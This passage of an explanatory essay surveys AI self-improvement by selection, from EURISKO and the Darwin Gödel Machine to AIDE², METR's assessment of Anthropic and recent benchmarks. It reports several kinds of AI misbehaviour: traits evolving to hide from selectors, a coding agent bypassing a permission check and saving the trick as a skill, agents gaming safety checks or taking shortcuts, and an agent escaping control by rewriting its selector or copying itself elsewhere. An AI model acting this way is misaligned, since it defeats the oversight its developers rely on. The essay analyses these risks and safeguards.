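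The comparison with dogs is most convincing for traits a breeder can see, such as biting. It is weaker for deception, which looks like good behaviour when it succeeds. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness from its selectors only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness begins. They also see no compelling reason to expect it to build up over many generations without the designers noticing.

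Ofria's experiment suggests that this is too hasty. His organisms had no motives to hide, and concealment still evolved step by step, because his test removed only the fast copiers that it could detect. The experiment shows that people can select against a trait and get a hidden version of it, although it is not a case of full domestication, since the organisms copied themselves and Ofria only removed some of the mutants. Harris's model, in which evolution maximises even a small reward for deceiving human judges, suggests the same.

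The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are domesticated in the sense that people control their reproduction, because a fixed program that people wrote chooses the parents. An agent that could rewrite that program or copy itself to other computers would be closer to feral. Boudry and Friederich expect that an intelligent system would then plan its own development, so selection still would not be blind. This offers little reassurance, because a system that selects its successors for its own purposes is no longer under human control.

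### Evolutionary safety

Most safety tests examine a system at one moment, but a self-improving system can pass a fault on to its descendants. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field of study for this problem. It compares two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One uses the trick once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would not remove the shortcut from the new model.

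They describe six ways in which safety can get worse over successive updates:

- The system's priorities drift away from what its designers intended.
- Later changes build on earlier mistakes.
- False or malicious information gets into the system's memory.
- Safeguards weaken while performance improves.
- The evaluator changes, or has a constant bias, so that selection favours the wrong updates.
- Unsafe habits spread to descendants or to other systems.

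A small risk per update can become a large one over many updates. If each update has a 1% chance of weakening a safeguard, and nobody notices or repairs the damage, there is about a 55% chance that at least one safeguard will be weaker after 80 updates.

Much of the evidence for these dangers is indirect. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's wider behaviour, and others in which hidden unsafe behaviour survived safety training. They point out that these results don't by themselves show that priorities drift over many rounds of self-improvement. A fault shared by several descendants may also have a common outside cause rather than being inherited. To find out, researchers need a record of where each change came from and separate tests of the descendants.

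Gong and colleagues recommend making safety checks part of selection, so that a high score can't make up for a broken permission rule. Candidates can then game these checks, as they can the rest of the fitness test. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour. For future systems, they suggest including a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest, like the protected code that Lenat had to add to EURISKO.

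## Has self-improvement by selection come before general AI?

Several systems that were clearly not general AI have improved themselves by selection, and a few also became better at producing improvements. Minsky expected self-improvement to produce intelligence, so whether it came "first" depends on where the broad abilities of current models came from, as well as on which happened earlier.

### Three orders of events

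A narrow self-improver might come before general AI. It would be good at designing programs like itself and at little else, and its work would later produce general ability. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a plan of this kind. A system with knowledge only of design would be good evidence for this order if its later versions were better at making improvements than its earlier ones, and if its range of abilities grew through its own changes rather than through more data from people.

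Alternatively, people might build a broad model by ordinary research and only then use it to improve its own design. Self-improvement would then start soon after models became broad enough, and the same process would fail with a narrow model. A researcher could test this by running the process on two models that program equally well, one trained on all kinds of text and the other only on code. If only the broad model improved, breadth would be necessary.

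Breadth and self-improvement might also grow together, with each model helping people build a slightly broader successor. Christiano and Drexler both expected something like this. AI would then do a gradually larger share of the research as the models became broader, and progress would slow if researchers had to go back to last year's models.

These orders can overlap. A narrow system could improve itself for a few rounds and then stall, years before a broad model improved itself more successfully.

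### AIDE², an eight-day unattended run

AIDE², introduced by the company Weco in 2026, is an attempt to improve a research agent through a selection loop. Weco's original agent, AIDE, does machine-learning engineering. AI Engineer describes AIDE as searching a tree of candidate programs, running experiments and returning to promising candidates to refine them. AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites the agent's code, tests the new version on a fixed budget, and keeps it if it beats the best version so far.

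The loop ran for 100 steps over eight days. According to Noqta, the loop rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and found seven successively better versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop, while the agents inside it used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that did as well as larger ones on the benchmarks and allowed many more trials for the same money. On benchmarks that had not guided the search, the evolved agents then beat the version that Weco's engineers had been refining for two years.

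Selection mattered here because even a strong model made about 13 failed proposals for every one that the loop kept. In ELITE's first successful generation, by contrast, six of the seven edits were useful.

It is less clear that the run was recursive. AIDE² improved an agent that improves machine-learning programs, which is not the same as improving the outer loop that improves the agent. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an introduction to recursive self-improvement, points out that nobody has shown the evolved agents to be better at improving another version. A direct test would have the best evolved agent run the outer loop for eight days, and compare the results with those of the old outer loop over the same time from the same starting point.

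Huxiu extends this verdict to the whole field, reporting useful closed loops but no public evidence that an improved system is better at making further improvements. This is slightly overstated, because evolved meta agents outperformed the original one in the Hyperagents experiments, although their advantage faded in longer runs.

### Comparing the systems

The table sets AIDE² beside the main systems from earlier sections. "Improver" again means everything that proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes.

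| System | Proposer | What could change | Did the improver improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Rules for a few fields | Concepts, heuristics, some slots | Slightly, with Lenat's help |
| Learned optimizers (2021) | Networks that only adjust numbers | One another's weights | Yes, within a fixed design |
| Evolution through Large Models | Small model trained on code edits | Robot programs, then the model itself | Yes, for one round of training |
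| STOP | GPT-4 | The improver's code | Yes for ordinary programs, unclear for improvers |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | Programs, including one used to train Gemini | Too little to measure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Agent code | Probably, judging by the frozen-editor run |
| Hyperagents | Broad language models | Agent code, including the meta agent | Yes, but the advantage faded |
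| AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7 | Code of the inner agent | Not shown |

Self-improvement by selection has therefore come before general AI, but only on a small scale. The learned optimizers of 2021 sped up their own training, although they could only adjust numbers. Neither they nor EURISKO gained abilities beyond their original kind of task.

The language-model systems fit the second order better. People built GPT-4 without any self-rewriting agent, and STOP used it the same year. The loops in the table drew on abilities that the models already had from training on human text.

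This history doesn't prove that a self-improver has to be broad. STOP's performance declined with GPT-3.5, but that model was also broad, so the experiment compared models that differed in skill rather than breadth. The small model trained on code edits is the closest example of a narrow proposer that works, but its training data included the messages programmers write in ordinary language to explain their changes.

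*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) defines self-improvement more strictly than the table does. It describes a single agent that edits its own code, and contrasts it with an earlier system in which one agent does the tasks and a separate agent improves it. By the paper's definition, the earlier system isn't self-improving, because a better task agent doesn't help make the next edit. AIDE² would not count either, unless Weco gave the evolved agent the outer loop's job.

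### What the companies report

AI companies use their models for far more of their research than running selection loops. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Engineers now direct and review the work instead of typing it. Anthropic says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

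Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure implies for research. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. To illustrate, suppose code and all other work contribute equally to research, and output is the square root of their product. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the code is padding, output only doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the assumption about quality is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warning.

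Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to self-improvement. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task stays the same, so later models are clearly better at this part of building a successor. However, the test cannot separate the contributions that people, computing power and earlier models made to the later models. The 52-fold gain on a test program also doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast.

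By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and did not help with anything else, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from Claude's help with the tasks that people still lead.

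OpenAI gives a similar account. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the human total. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing power had grown a lot too.

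People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Indices of self-improvement

OpenAI also scores its models on self-improvement with what it calls the RSI Index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. According to Huxiu, the tasks include finding faults in research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The scores therefore show which model is better at this work, but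 not how close the company is to recursive self-improvement.

A public benchmark from the company Scale AI makes the scoring clearer. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers contributed. Each task gives an agent a working baseline and up to 12 hours on one of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes on a hidden test:

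score = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (best possible result − baseline).

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71%.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. But scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only about a month earlier, scored 24.9%.

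Yi and Gosai conclude that "Recursive self-improvement isn't here yet". The benchmark supports the narrower conclusion that agents are still poor at much of the research needed to build a successor. It doesn't compare an agent's later improvements with its earlier ones, so a system with a low score could still be slightly recursive. A perfect result is also impossible on some tasks, and 12 chip-hours may be too little compute to test ideas about pre-training.

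### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has tried to measure how AI affects a whole company's research. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

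The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range over other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
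| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

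METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

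The 80% matters more for recursion than the doubling does, but the public evidence for it is weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even those who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. In a frozen-copy test of a whole company, some research teams would keep last year's models while comparable teams used the newest ones. METR had no such test, so its 80% remains an informed guess.

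Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company's public report described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private report's leading indicators.

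METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design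 new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Selection loops and AI-assisted research

If AI caused most of METR's doubling, that effect is much larger than any selection loop has had on the training of its own model. AlphaEvolve's best-documented contribution was a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The two figures measure different things, but a company's overall speed-up is poor evidence for self-improvement by selection, because most of the help that OpenAI describes is ordinary work such as writing code, answering technical questions and watching over training runs. For example, an agent that finds a fault in a computer cluster at night speeds up research without producing variants to select from.

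All research proposes ideas, tests them and keeps the best, so calling all of it "selection" would make the claim nearly empty. People also do much of the selecting at these companies. It is more useful to ask how often an automatic test decides what survives.

By that standard, selection has a larger part in training than in agent code. Companies improve their models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model writes answers to a problem, an automatic check finds the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The check works much like a fitness test, although gradient descent makes the changes and no population of models competes. Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with many recent gains in code and mathematics in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If reinforcement learning also made the models better research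 assistants, selection in this looser sense contributed to the acceleration that METR measured, but METR's estimate doesn't show how much of AI's contribution came from it.

### Has recursion begun?

Some researchers think a weak form of recursion began years ago. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist quoted in Fortune, points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, differs with him more over the definition than the facts. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs its successors by itself. He calls this "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" and thinks companies are getting close to it.

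Mowshowitz takes METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Extrapolating from a doubling is risky, though, because AI could double a company's pace once without causing further acceleration. Anthropic also withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't assess that part of the argument.

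Liu and colleagues, who survey self-improving agents, are more cautious. They place recursive self-improvement last of seven milestones, after systems that revise their answers, retrain their models, rewrite their agent code or generate their own practice tasks and feedback. They also warn that a self-improvement loop can change the wrong component, because a failure may come from the model, the agent code or their interaction.

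Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In his view, each loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal, and a signal that works for one task may not work for another. Copies of the same model also tend to repeat one another, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded their work. The agents could build an experiment but failed to use feedback or give up approaches that were obviously not working.

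This is good evidence that agents cannot run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence against a selection loop, where the archive and the fitness test determine which approaches are abandoned. Salvaggio's question about the self is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent's score rises from 50 to 80 because its owners install a newer model. The agent code has not improved itself, but if the old agent helped to train the new model, the company may have improved itself. Anyone who claims self-improvement therefore has to name the system that both makes the changes and benefits from them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine that system is the agent code, while in METR's assessment it is a company, including its staff, models and computers.

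### How the answer depends on the definitions

The date of general AI is as uncertain as the date of recursion. Huang and Brockman's statements place general AI in September 2026 or earlier, while ARC Prize and the stricter definitions place it in the future. The table combines these two views with four meanings of self-improvement.

| Meaning of self-improvement | If general AI arrived in September 2026 | If it has not arrived |
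|---|---|---|
| An improver gets better than a frozen copy of itself, even briefly | Self-improvement came first, by 2021 | Self-improvement came first |
| An agent rewrites its own code and becomes a better editor | Self-improvement came first, on modest evidence from 2025 | Self-improvement came first |
| AI speeds up the research of the company that builds it | Self-improvement probably came first | Self-improvement probably came first |
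| AI develops its successors without people | General AI came first | Still open |

The answer changes under the strictest meaning, which is in common use. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous research on language models, defines recursive self-improvement as developing successors without human involvement, and leaves open when this will happen. Under the other three meanings, self-improvement came before general AI even if Huang is right. But selection produced most of the improvement only in the second row and in some cases of the first.

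### Does a broad proposer concede the point?

Sceptics such as Lou Steinberg argued that a program could not write programs well without wide knowledge of the world. Someone who shares that view could cite the self-rewriting agents as proof. Researchers tried narrow proposers for decades with little success, and the loops began to work well only when they used a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, most of general AI came first, and selection then made the final improvements.

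The usual reply is that a model can have broad abilities without being general. The models behind STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine were much weaker than those of late 2026, and even the later ones fail at work that skilled people manage, such as designing a useful evaluation or recognising that a line of research is hopeless. A self-improvement loop that works with the earlier models doesn't need a model as general as a human.

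Both sides are partly right. The old claim was that a self-improver would need both broad knowledge and human-level ability across the board. The record supports the first requirement for improving ordinary software, where every successful proposer in the table had learned from a large body of human work, but it counts against the second. The learned optimizers show that even broad knowledge is unnecessary for improving only a set of numbers.

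A narrower version of the early-start argument is still possible. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that AI will match the best human AI researchers in a couple of months, and that this will lead to AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. If that happened, a system with broad knowledge but uneven abilities would do the research that made it general. Its breadth would have come from people, as Steinberg's argument requires, and it would gain its remaining abilities through self-improvement, much as Minsky expected. Selection might play only a small part, since an AI that understood its own design well would need to test far fewer variants.
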